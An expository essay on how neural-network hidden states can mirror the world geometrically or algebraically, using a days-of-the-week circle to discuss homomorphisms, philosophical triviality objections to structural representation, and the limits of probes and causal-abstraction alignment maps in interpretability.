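# How internal representations mirror the world: geometric and algebraic correspondence, and what each lets us read from hidden states

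## Two ways an internal state can match the world: by distances and by operations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, that make up its *hidden state* for that input. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the *activation space*. The layers move these points around. The points are related to the words or objects in the input, since the network's output depends on them, but we can't tell what a list of numbers represents just by looking at it.

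Psychologists and philosophers faced the same problem long ago with mental images and brain activity, and many of them answered that an internal state matches the world through shared structure, which can take two forms. In a *geometric correspondence*, distances, angles or neighbourhoods among internal states mirror those among the things represented. In an *algebraic correspondence*, operations on internal states combine in the same way as the corresponding changes in the world, whatever the distances between states. Either can hold without the other, and they need different tests.

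The days of the week illustrate the difference. We can number them from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and consider changes that shift every day forward by the same number of days. The shifts wrap around at the end of the week, so five days after Friday is Wednesday. Any two shifts combine into a single shift, and any shift can be undone by another. Mathematicians call a set of changes with these properties a *group*. The rotations of an object in space also form a group.

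### Maps that preserve structure

To compare the week with a set of hidden states, we need an encoding, which is a rule that assigns a state to each day. The encoding is a *structure-preserving map*, or *homomorphism*, if certain relations or operations, chosen beforehand, carry over from the days to the states. It is an *isomorphism* if it also gives different days different states and the map from those states back to the days preserves the same structure.

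A map f preserves operations when f(x₁ ∗ x₂) = f(x₁) ⊗ f(x₂), where ∗ combines things on one side of the map and ⊗ combines them on the other. Combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each one and then combining them. Logarithms are a familiar example, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which is the principle slide rules worked on.

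The structure to be preserved has to be chosen beforehand because, as the philosopher Alistair Isaac points out in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (2019), a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning without it. His example is the counting numbers and the fractions. They can be paired off with none left over, so they are isomorphic as bare sets. But there is another fraction between any two fractions, while no counting number lies between 2 and 3, so they are not isomorphic as ordered sets. Similarly, the seven days of the week match the seven notes of a scale, or any other seven things, but only in number. The match becomes informative only when somebody specifies which relations among the days should be preserved.

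### Geometric correspondence

Maps differ in which structure they preserve. Isaac contrasts a contour map of northern California, which preserves gradations of distance and height, with the map of the London Underground, which preserves only the connections between stations and the colours of the lines. Measuring the Underground map with a ruler would give a traveller the wrong distances, even though the map shows the connections correctly.

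The contour map has a *metric* correspondence to its region, meaning that distances on the map are proportional to distances in the region. The Underground map has a *topological* correspondence, which survives any stretching that doesn't tear the sheet or glue parts of it together, so a loop remains a loop. Neuroscientists also call a map *topographic* when cells that respond to neighbouring things sit next to each other in the tissue. In most layers of a language model, the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary, so topographic correspondence matters mainly for brains and for vision networks whose units form a grid.

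We can encode the weekdays by placing day x on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πkx/7, where k is a whole number and 2π is one full turn. With k = 1, each day lies 51.4° beyond the day before it, so the seven points form a ring in calendar order, and Monday's nearest neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday.

We must also choose which distance to measure. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a theory of position coding in the brain, distinguishes distances along the surface on which the states lie, distances straight through activity space, and the geometry that a later stage recovers when it decodes the states. On the weekday circle, days that are three apart are exactly three times as far from each other as adjacent days if we measure along the circle, but only 2.25 times as far if we measure in a straight line, because the line cuts across the circle. Both measures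 preserve the order of the calendar distances, but only distance along the circle preserves their proportions.

### Algebraic correspondence and the commuting square

The test for algebraic correspondence compares two routes from a state of the world to an internal state. One can change the world and then encode the result, or encode the world as it was and then apply an internal operation. The correspondence holds if both routes end at the same point:

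encode(change(s)) = operation(encode(s))

The two routes form the sides of a square diagram, and mathematicians say that the square *commutes*. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) bases its account of how an agent's internal states can reflect the symmetries of its world on this condition, written as g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every world state w and every change g in the group. An encoding f that meets the condition is *equivariant*, meaning that a change in the input produces a predictable matching change in the internal state. *Invariance* is the special case in which the internal state stays the same when the input changes.

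On the weekday circle with k = 1, moving one day later corresponds to a rotation by 51.4°. Encoding Tuesday and then rotating gives the same point as advancing to Wednesday and then encoding.

The operations must also compose as the changes do. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, state this requirement for an animal that tracks its position in the dark by adding up its own movements. The animal's position corresponds to a list of, say, 200 firing rates, and each movement to a transformation of that list. A movement of zero must leave the list unchanged, and a movement made in two parts must produce the same list as the whole movement made at once. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) states the requirement in its standard mathematical form, that the map from changes to operations must be a homomorphism.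 For the days of the week, this means that the operation for two days followed by the operation for three days equals the operation for five, and that applying the one-day operation seven times leaves the state unchanged.

If every square commutes exactly, composition follows automatically for the encoded states. In practice squares commute only approximately, so composition becomes a separate requirement. Suppose a network turns its state by 51° for each day instead of 51.43°. A test of single steps would barely detect the error. But after sixty steps the state has fallen behind by half the gap between two days, and beyond that point a readout that picks the nearest day will pick the wrong one.

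Some encodings have no matching operation. Suppose all five working days share one state and the two weekend days share another. A one-day shift should leave Monday's state at "working day" but change Friday's to "weekend". No single operation can do both, because Monday and Friday have the same state. Merging days causes this problem only when the same shift should take them to different states. If all seven days share one state (k = 0 in the formula), the square commutes with "do nothing" as the operation for every shift. That encoding is a homomorphism, but it is useless as a calendar because it doesn't distinguish between days.

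At the other extreme, an encoding that keeps all the days apart always admits a matching operation. Higgins and colleagues construct it by going back from the internal state to the state of the world, making the change there, and encoding again. Even seven points scattered at random have a matching operation in this sense. This is one source of the old complaint that isomorphisms are too common to explain what a state represents, a complaint Whitmyer (2000) shares in *Isomorphism in mind*. An algebraic claim about a network therefore needs more than the existence of an operation. It may require the operation to be simple, for instance the same linear map (a fixed rule for multiplying and adding the numbers that make up the state) wherever the state lies, or it may require the network itself to carry out the operation.

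### The same algebra with different neighbours

With k = 2, the weekdays sit on the same circle, but each day is now 102.9° past the day before it. Moving one day later is still an exact rotation, so the algebraic structure is fully preserved. Applying the rotation twice moves the point two days later, and applying it seven times returns the point to its start, after two full turns instead of one.

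However, the days now have different nearest neighbours. Three steps of 102.9° come to 308.6°, which is only 51.4° short of a full turn. The nearest neighbours of Monday (day 0) are now Thursday and Friday (days 3 and 4), and Tuesday is farther away. The straight-line distances on a circle of radius 1 are as follows.

| Days apart in the week | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 6) | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
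| 2 (or 5) | 1.56 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 (or 4) | 1.95 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

The same three distances occur in all three circles, but between different pairs of days. The k = 2 states still encode the calendar order, because multiplying every angle by four turns the k = 2 circle into the k = 1 circle. A later stage that does this recovers the order without loss. However, a similarity measure applied to the k = 2 states would rate Monday as most like Thursday and Friday, so someone who expected adjacent days to be close together might wrongly conclude that the order is missing. Networks trained to add with a wrap-around learn circles of this kind, with various values of k.

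Systems with k = 1 and k = 2 do the same sums, but their different geometries lead to different mistakes when there is noise. If a small random error shifts the state for Monday, the k = 1 system will most likely mistake it for Tuesday or Sunday, and the k = 2 system for Thursday or Friday.

### The right distances without the operation

If we instead place the days on a straight line, at positions 0 to 6, "one day later" means one step to the right. The steps add up correctly until Sunday, where the next step leads off the end of the line instead of back to Monday. Higgins and colleagues found this defect in a network trained to compress images into a few numbers. The images showed a small grid world in which an object moved up, down and sideways, changed colour, and reappeared at the opposite edge when it left the grid. The network learned to give horizontal position, vertical position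 and colour an axis each. Moves along these axes combined approximately as they should, but they did not wrap around. The researchers then wrote by hand an encoding that does wrap around, with one circle for each quantity and rotations as the operations.

In a second case, the distances are all correct. Suppose that a system stores the seven points of the k = 1 circle in a table and uses them only for comparison. Given two days, it looks up both points and measures the distance between them. A mathematician could describe the step from Tuesday's point to Wednesday's as a rotation by 51.4°, but the rotation would be only part of that description, because the system never produces one day's state from another's.

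Such a store is hard to tell apart from a system that calculates with days. A *probe*, a small model trained to read a given quantity from hidden states, would read the day from the store without error, and a plot of the states would show a perfect ring. Even an *intervention*, an edit to a hidden state made to see how the later computation or output changes, can mislead. If an experimenter rotates the store's Tuesday by 51.4°, the result is the store's Wednesday, and whatever reads the state afterwards will treat it as Wednesday. But the experimenter performed that operation, whereas a system that calculates with days would perform it in a step of its own, for example when the input asks for the day after Tuesday.

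The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel's term "functioning homomorphism" includes this requirement. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a University of Basel course text, explains that a functioning homomorphism must preserve structure, and that the operations on the internal symbols must guide behaviour effectively. The store preserves plenty of structure, but it functions only as a table of distances.

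### How operations restrict distances

Although neither form of correspondence implies the other, some kinds of operation put tight limits on the distances. Rotations are the important case, because a rotation moves points without changing how far apart they are. Write v for the state of Monday and R for the rotation that adds a day. Day a then has the state Rᵃv and day b the state Rᵇv. Rotating both of them back by a days leaves their distance as it was, so

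‖Rᵃv − Rᵇv‖ = ‖v − Rᵇ⁻ᵃv‖

and the right-hand side contains only the difference between the days. Monday must lie as far from Wednesday as Thursday lies from Saturday. Seven days make 21 pairs, and without the rotation each pair could have its own distance. With it there are only three distances left to set, for one, two and three days apart.

The rotation does not set those three distances. The circles for k = 1, 2 and 3 give three different arrangements, and a hidden state with enough dimensions can contain all three circles at once, each with its own radius. If the k = 1 circle is much larger than the others, days that are close together in the week lie close together in the space. If the three radii are equal, every day lies equally far from every other day (2.65 units, for radii of 1), and a single rotation of the whole space still adds a day. The simplest version of this last arrangement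 is a row of seven slots with a 1 in the slot for today and 0 in the others. Moving the 1 along by one slot adds a day.

Operations other than rotations restrict the distances much less. Stretching the k = 1 circle to three times its width makes it an ellipse with Monday at one end. Adding a day is still a single linear map, and applying it seven times still returns to the starting day. But the distance between consecutive days now varies from 0.87 to 2.55, and Tuesday is closer to Sunday than to Wednesday.

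Language data show something close to the rotational case. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives that the months should lie on circles from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends mostly on the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to groups in general. They study word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from the words that appear near it. On a Wikipedia text of 17 million words and word pieces, they found the months on one circle with neighbours about 31° apart and on another with neighbours about 66° apart, where perfect symmetry would give 30° and 60°. The average cosine between predicted and measured positions was 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement),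 compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

In this theory, the symmetry of the data alone yields the circles, and the actual frequencies of the words determine only the radii. With a richer symmetry, fewer values depend on the frequencies, as the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales show. A table of how often each pair of chords occurs together has 300 independent entries. If transposing both chords by the same interval doesn't change how often they occur together, 26 remain. If inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords, doesn't change it either, 19 remain. Those 19 numbers still account for 82% of the variation in the full table, compared with 83% for the 26.

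*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) makes a similar prediction for language models themselves, about the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word. For the days of the week, the similarity of two such vectors should depend mainly on how many days apart they are, with Sunday and Monday counted as one day apart.

None of this shows that a model adds days by rotation. The symmetry here lies in the text, and a table learned from symmetrical text will be symmetrical whether or not the network ever turns one entry into the next. The argument from operations to distances has only a weak converse. If the distance between any two days depends only on the difference between them, then some rigid motion of the space shifts every day to the next, but this doesn't show that the network performs that motion.

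Work on position coding treats the algebraic and geometric conditions as separate. Besides requiring that movements compose, Gao and colleagues impose isotropic scaling, which means that from any given position, a small step of a given length must change the internal state by the same amount in every direction. Together, the two conditions make the internal states near each position a scale copy of the surrounding ground, enlarged or reduced by some factor s. This provides resistance to noise, which composition alone does not guarantee. When random errors disturb the firing rates, the expected squared error in the decoded position is proportional to 1/s², so doubling s cuts the error to a quarter.

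The algebra of movements may determine the topology of the code. Xu and colleagues argue that a bounded, connected code must be a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, if two-dimensional movements can be added in any order with the same result. They also derive the torus geometrically, by requiring a flat map without edges. The torus alone doesn't determine where individual units become active. In their simulations, units became active in a hexagonal pattern of places, like the grid cells of the rat brain, only when the torus was of intermediate size. The pattern blurred on a small torus and became square on a large one.

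### Why no state need look like its object

On the k = 1 circle, the state for Tuesday is the pair of numbers (0.62, 0.78), but nothing about these numbers is specific to Tuesday. If we rotate the whole plane by 90°, Tuesday becomes (−0.78, 0.62) and every other day's numbers change too, but all the distances stay the same and a rotation by 51.4° still adds a day. The states match the week only through the relations between them, which we can't find by studying a single state.

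The psychologist Roger Shepard named this idea *second-order isomorphism* around 1970. In a second-order isomorphism, relations among internal states mirror relations among objects, though no single state resembles its object. For example, the internal state of someone who sees a square need not be square, but it should be more similar to the state the same person has when seeing a rectangle than to the state produced by a green flash or a taste. The older view, that a mental image has something of the object's shape or colour, would be a first-order isomorphism.

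Shepard's term covers both geometric and algebraic correspondence, which is convenient in philosophy but less so in the study of networks. Similarity between shapes is a matter of distance, and so of geometric correspondence. Isaac, however, explains the term with Shepard's later work on mental rotation in mind, and describes a match between operations: transformations of a mental image correspond to rotations of an object. Shepard combined the two kinds in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (2001). He proposed that the mind represents the positions of objects as points in a six-dimensional space, whose form depends on the group of rigid motions, and represents their motions as the most direct paths between those points.

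Mental rotation experiments measured how long people take to compare objects in different orientations. The results suggest that an imagined object passes through intermediate states that correspond to intermediate orientations. Geoffrey Hinton accepted this in 1979, but he and Shepard both noted that internal changes can correspond closely to external ones without the internal states being spatial copies of the objects.

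## Arguments about whether shared structure fixes what a state represents

If no internal state resembles its object, then what the states represent must depend entirely on the relations between them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell took a similar view of perception in *The Analysis of Matter*, arguing that our experiences correspond to the outside world in structure and that structure is therefore all we can know of it. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about the world. His reply is the source of the triviality objection, which applies to any theory that says one thing represents another because they share structure.

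### Why some map always exists

The objection starts from the mathematical view of a relation as a list of pairs. On this view, "the day before" is the list Monday–Tuesday, Tuesday–Wednesday and so on. Any seven other things, such as hidden states or coins, can each be matched with a different day, in any way we like. We can then write a second list that pairs two of these things whenever the first list pairs their days, in the same order. This second list is also a relation, and it has the same structure as the first because we built it that way. The same method works for any structure and any collection with enough members. The claim that *some* relation among a network's states mirrors the order of the week therefore implies only that the network has at least seven states.

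We can try this on the k = 1 circle by numbering its seven places from 0 to 6 in order around it and assigning the days to them at random.

| Day | Place on the circle | Places forward to the next day | Distance to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Thursday | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Friday | 2 | 4 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 6 | 5 | 1.56 |
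| Sunday | 4 | 3 | 1.95 |

Suppose "one day later" means moving one step along the cycle 0 → 3 → 5 → 1 → 2 → 6 → 4 → 0, where the numbers are places on the circle. Two steps followed by three give the same result as five, seven steps lead back to the start, and every square commutes. The scrambled points are therefore isomorphic to the week by the formal definition. But the rule came from the table, and nobody could have found it by studying the circle.

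Seven days can be assigned to seven places on a circle in 5,040 ways, and all of them pass if we can choose the rule for adding a day to fit the assignment. If we require in advance that the same rotation add a day from every place, only 42 pass (six possible rotations, each with seven starting places), or one in 120. If we instead require in advance that adjacent days occupy adjacent places, 14 pass, or one in 360.

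Hilary Putnam extended the objection to processes in 1988. Suppose a simple machine passes through the states A, B, A, B. We can match a stone warming in the sun to this machine by dividing the morning into four stretches. We define "A" as whatever condition the stone was in during the first or third stretch, and "B" as whatever condition it was in during the second or fourth. The stone then passes through the machine's states in the right order. By the same method it could run through the days of the week, so a match between sequences of operations is as easy to obtain as a match between static relations.

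### Replies that restrict the relations

Isaac answers that Newman and Putnam confuse two levels of isomorphism claim. At the mathematical level, we compare two models, and the comparison can be exact. At the conceptual level, we claim that something about the internal state corresponds to something about the world, and that it does so for a reason. Putnam stipulates a model of the stone that has the states he wants, then treats a fact about the model as a fact about the stone. Isaac compares this to reordering the fractions so that they line up with the counting numbers, which would convince nobody that the fractions in their usual order have the same structure as the counting numbers in theirs.

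His example of the proper procedure is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. The wiring from the eye gave them reason to expect some structure-preserving map, but they did not know which features of the scene it preserved. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then a slide pushed too far into the projector swept a line across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells responded to moving edges at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel had to discover this relation among the features that actually reached the cells, whereas Putnam could stipulate his mapping.

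Others who answered Newman gave certain relations a special standing in nature. Russell conceded the objection in a letter to Newman and proposed a relation that we can perceive directly, and David Lewis later held that only "natural" relations are eligible when we interpret a theory. Isaac requires only that investigators had already accepted the relation as a candidate and that some mechanism produces the map.

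Isaac's two requirements rule out the stone, but they leave some cases open in a trained network. The network has a mechanism that maps each day's name to a state, and that mechanism could easily put the days in scrambled positions, as a lookup table would. The states might also match two different structures, each of which a researcher could have named in advance, and the requirements don't determine which one the states represent.

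Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, restricts the relations further. He describes a scrambled thermometer in which 0 °C corresponds to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. The mapping is a homomorphism under an invented order that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5, but the device would not work as a thermometer. Maley therefore admits only relations that belong to the magnitudes themselves, such as "greater than". In a working thermometer, the column never falls as the temperature rises, although it may stand still for changes finer than its resolution. A grey photograph extends the idea to two dimensions, because its points keep their relative positions and the grey level at each point follows the amount of light. Maley concludes that structural representation is analog representation, often with more than one dimension.

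If we take distance as the magnitude, the k = 1 circle passes Maley's test, because states lie farther apart the more days separate them. The k = 2 circle fails, even though a single rotation adds a day there too. Used this way, the restriction protects claims of geometric correspondence but misses an algebraic one. Maley also sets aside the question of what makes anything a representation, and grants that order-preserving maps are still fairly easy to find.

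### Replies that appeal to use

Gallistel's functioning homomorphism must preserve structure and guide behaviour. Causal processes, such as those of the senses, must also establish the map from the world to states.

On this account, the scrambled week fails if the made-up rule exists only in our table, because nothing in the system follows the rule. But suppose a network has learned to move its state from place 0 to 3, from 3 to 5 and so on whenever its input mentions the following day, and answers questions about dates correctly as a result. Then the scramble is a functioning homomorphism, although its distances are useless. So whether Newman's construction works depends on whether the system itself follows the rule, not on how strange the rule is.

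Gallistel also grades such systems by how much they do with their states. At the bottom are "nominal" representations, like the numbers on football shirts. We can use them to tell whether the player who scored also committed the foul, but adding two of them tells us nothing. At the top are systems like the one that adds up an animal's movements to track its position. A network that only checks whether two dates fall on the same day uses its day states as nominal representations, even if they form a neat ring.

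The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that the correspondence be *exploitable*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) divides this requirement into two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the relation between states. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and their hues might happen to mirror some relation in the world, but no process in the brain responds to hue. The second is success relevance, which means that the system performs its tasks well because the relation matches that particular part of the world. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies, even if its brain responded to the distances among its states.

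The place cells of the rat hippocampus are a better candidate, because the brain may use the relations between them. Each cell is most active when the animal is in a certain location, and cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections. In several models of route planning, the resting animal's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

Shea's criterion covers both geometric and algebraic correspondence, since even the store of weekday points, which only compares distances, exploits its geometry. Gallistel's emphasis on operations suits algebraic correspondence better.

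### Doubts about the category

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that "use" narrows things down as much as these replies assume. He considers a cell in a cricket's ear that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as often when it is on as when it is off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. The relation "50 times as high" between firing rates then mirrors the relation "20,000 times as high" between sound frequencies, and the cricket escapes because the cell's states match the sounds. On a loose definition, this detector is a structural representation, just as a map of Europe is. Marco Facchin and other critics pressed this point, which is a problem for the loose definition because many philosophers introduced structural representation to distinguish maps from mere detectors.

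Artiga takes from earlier work a test of whether a system uses the relation between its states. The test is to weaken the match between that relation and the one between the objects, while leaving each state matched to its own object, and see whether performance suffers. If a drug made the cricket's cell fire 100 times as often instead of 50, the cricket would escape just as well, so it never used the relation. The topographic layout of the visual cortex may also fail the test. If the layout serves only to save wiring, moving the cells while keeping their connections would not affect performance.

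Artiga then tightens the definition in stages.

| What the system must do | A case that qualifies | A case that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Use its individual states, helped by the match | The cricket's ultrasound cell | |
| Use the relations between states as well | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | The cricket's cell |
| Contain a component that responds to the relation | Neurons that fire in step for features of one object | Probably the bee's learned link |
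| Perform varied mathematical operations on the states | A bee's comparison of a remembered view with the present one | Probably the neurons that fire in step |

The bee's learned link qualifies at the second stage because its strength should follow a stable connection in the world. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees there learn to associate pink with nectar, but the association stops guiding them to it when the paint disappears, while bees beside a field of sunflowers can keep relying on what they learned. In the last row, the bee compares a stored view of a feeding place with what it sees now and moves to reduce the difference.

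He argues that no stage gives the defenders what they want. The loose definitions include detectors. The strict ones add conditions that may provide most of the explanation, leaving little for shared structure to explain. What remains may not be a single scientific kind. Facchin has moved towards a similar view. Maley reports that Facchin has withdrawn his earlier argument because it treated different types as one, and that he now distinguishes at least four things called structural representation.

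These doubts count against treating "structural representation" as one thing with one explanation. They are less of a problem for studying a particular network, where the aim, as in Artiga's test, is to find out which relations among its states matter and for what.

### Whether a language model's structure is about the world

The problem of success relevance is especially acute for a language model that learns only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islanders. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages and eventually answers in place of one of them, but it has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to be about nothing. Structural correspondence seemed to solve this, because a pattern of states can mirror part of the world without having been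 in contact with it.

Williams warns against accepting this solution too quickly. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that three language models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. But people's use of colour words also follows the similarities between colours. A model might rely only on its match with word use, making the match with the colours a by-product. The same may be true of the circles in which models arrange months, since these follow from the statistics of text.

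He finds some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that adding the same vector to a model's state changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" and "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Success relevance is harder to judge, because it depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków so quietly that most people kept writing "Warsaw", a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting text.

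Following Shea, Williams looks for the task in the training history. Training on next-word prediction reinforces probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Later training on human ratings favours answers that people judge helpful and honest, and he argues that this gives the model tasks in which truth matters. One may object that the ratings reflect what the raters believe. Raters who had missed the news from Poland would also reward "Warsaw". The argument therefore works best where raters can check the facts.

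The task alone doesn't settle which structure a model uses. A model that only predicts text might still represent the real capitals to make its prediction, for example when it imitates someone who is bad at geography. Williams proposes adjusting a layer's geometry towards the real relation between countries and capitals, and separately towards the statistics of the words. The two should differ for pairs such as Australia and Sydney, which probably occur together more often than Australia and Canberra. The model exploits whichever structure improves performance more when the layer is adjusted towards it. For a model trained only on prediction, "performance" must mean the probability it assigns to the text, and for one trained on ratings it must include truth. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023, in which they pushed the states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates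 and the models' answers got worse. However, they did not try adjusting the states towards the word statistics, and they scored models trained only on prediction by whether the answers were true.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between states represents something only if some operation in the network uses that relation. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain attention heads, which compare the states at different positions in a text and set how much each position draws on the others. A recurrent network compresses the text so far into one hidden state and has no step that compares two word vectors. The same arrangement of word vectors could therefore represent relations in a transformer but not in a recurrent network.

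For this reason Mallory rejects Maley's view that structural representation is the same as analog representation. An orderly arrangement can be useful even when no computation uses it, because a small error in the state makes the content only slightly wrong. But adding orderly dimensions to a state does not add operations that are sensitive to them.

Attention also shows that the relation a network uses can differ from the one an observer measures. An attention head multiplies one state by a learned matrix W_Q and the other by a second learned matrix W_K, and then takes the dot product of the results:

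score = (h₁W_Q) · (h₂W_K)

Two states that lie far apart may get a high score, and close neighbours a low one.

### Changing the coordinates

This gap between measured and used relations is quite general. Let h be a hidden state and g the rest of the network, so that the output is g(h). Replace h by A(h), where A is any reversible change of coordinates, and let the next layer undo the change before it does anything else. If T₁ and T₂ are operations on the old states, the matching operations on the new ones are AT₁A⁻¹ and AT₂A⁻¹. Then

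g(A⁻¹(A(h))) = g(h)

(AT₁A⁻¹)(AT₂A⁻¹) = A(T₁T₂)A⁻¹

Behaviour stays the same for every input (first line), and the operations combine as they did before (second line). Distances may change, because A may stretch some directions and squeeze others.

If a network's states for the weekdays contain two circles, one with k = 1 and radius 1 and one with k = 2 and radius 0.1, Monday lies 0.88 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. Suppose a second network is identical except that it shrinks the first circle to a tenth of its size and enlarges the second tenfold, and its next layer reverses both changes. Monday then lies 1.57 from Tuesday but only 0.89 from Thursday. A similarity measure based on these distances would rank Tuesday and Thursday in opposite orders for the two networks, though both networks give the same answer to every question. Adding a day is also the same operation in both, a turn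 of 51.4° in the plane of the first circle and 102.9° in the plane of the second.

How much an observer can rely on depends on which changes of coordinates the next layer could absorb.

| Changes of coordinates allowed | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | Distances and angles | The individual numbers |
| Any reversible linear map | Straight lines, and what a linear probe can read | Distances, angles and nearest neighbours |
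| Any continuous map with a continuous inverse | Loops in a continuous family of states | Straight lines |
| Any one-to-one map | Which states are distinct | Everything geometric |

The composition of operations survives in every row, provided that we transform the operations along with the states.

The argument compares finished networks and does not show that training is equally likely to produce each of them. Noise inside a network, or a penalty on large weights, can favour some coordinates over others. In real designs, a layer also can't always compensate for a change of coordinates. For example, transformers usually rescale each state by its own spread before using it, so stretching the coordinates would alter the result unless something undid the stretch first. Distances can therefore be good evidence when there is reason to think the network, or the process that trained it, is sensitive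 to them.

### Importing an operation

Composition survives so easily because a one-to-one map can carry an operation with it. Mathematicians call this transport of structure. Suppose that φ maps hidden states one-to-one onto objects that we know how to add. We can then define a new addition on the hidden states themselves:

h₁ ⊕ h₂ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) + φ(h₂))

Every law of ordinary addition now holds for ⊕. For instance, how the terms are grouped makes no difference, because φ maps both (h₁ ⊕ h₂) ⊕ h₃ and h₁ ⊕ (h₂ ⊕ h₃) to φ(h₁) + φ(h₂) + φ(h₃). These laws follow from the definition of ⊕, so no measurement of the network could have contradicted them.

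In the scrambled week, let φ map each place to the number of its day, counting from Monday as 0. Place 3 is Tuesday (1) and place 1 is Thursday (3). The day numbers add up to 4, which is Friday, and Friday is at place 2, so 3 ⊕ 1 = 2. The arithmetic is correct, but it comes entirely from φ.

Researchers can train a reversible neural network to serve as φ, and the imported operation ⊕ may then work very well. If φ is part of the system and the system computes with ⊕, the algebra belongs to the system. If a researcher adds φ afterwards, good results on the training examples show only that φ was flexible enough to fit them. The algebra becomes a discovery about the system if ⊕ also predicts what the system's own later steps do to states that weren't used to fit φ.

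### Aligning a network with almost any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test of the network's behaviour can also be trivial if the map is unrestricted. Such a test may then fail to exclude structure that exists only in the analyst's description, which was the purpose of appealing to use.

*Causal abstraction* is a method for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher chooses a reversible alignment map φ and assigns some coordinates of φ(h), where h is the hidden state, to each intermediate value in the algorithm. To test this assignment, the researcher takes those coordinates from the network's run on one input, inserts them into its run on another, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network's answer matches the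 answer the algorithm gives after the same exchange. This test is a form of the commuting square in which the change is an exchange of values.

Their theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
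4. The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions there is always an alignment map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly on exchanges of values that actual inputs can produce. By the second assumption, the hidden state still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute the algorithm's intermediate value and put it in its own coordinate. After an exchange, φ⁻¹ can map to a hidden state from which the later layers produce the required answer. The third assumption ensures that such a state exists. The alignment map therefore performs the computation that a perfect match is taken to show in the network.

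The assumptions are fairly mild, though not certain to hold. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle when a model's final layer is too narrow to produce every word.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues go beyond the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one, language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's intermediate value recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a flexible non-linear map aligned models of every size with the algorithm, and the alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. In a small network that judged whether pairs of inputs were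 equal, such maps reached over 80% alignment before any training. After training, alignment with two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer under linear maps, but not under non-linear ones.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. For one algorithm in the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible ones were too small. In the language models, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, because what the map had learned about particular names did not carry over to new ones.

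The result weakens Gallistel's and Shea's replies when an experimenter accesses the states through a map. Changing a state and observing the expected behaviour is good evidence of use only if the map could not have produced that behaviour by itself.

### Restrictions on the map

The most common restriction is to linear maps. For the 410-million-parameter model in the names task, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that the linear maps were measuring something in the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this inference, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the network stores the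 information linearly. In other cases, a map's accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this.

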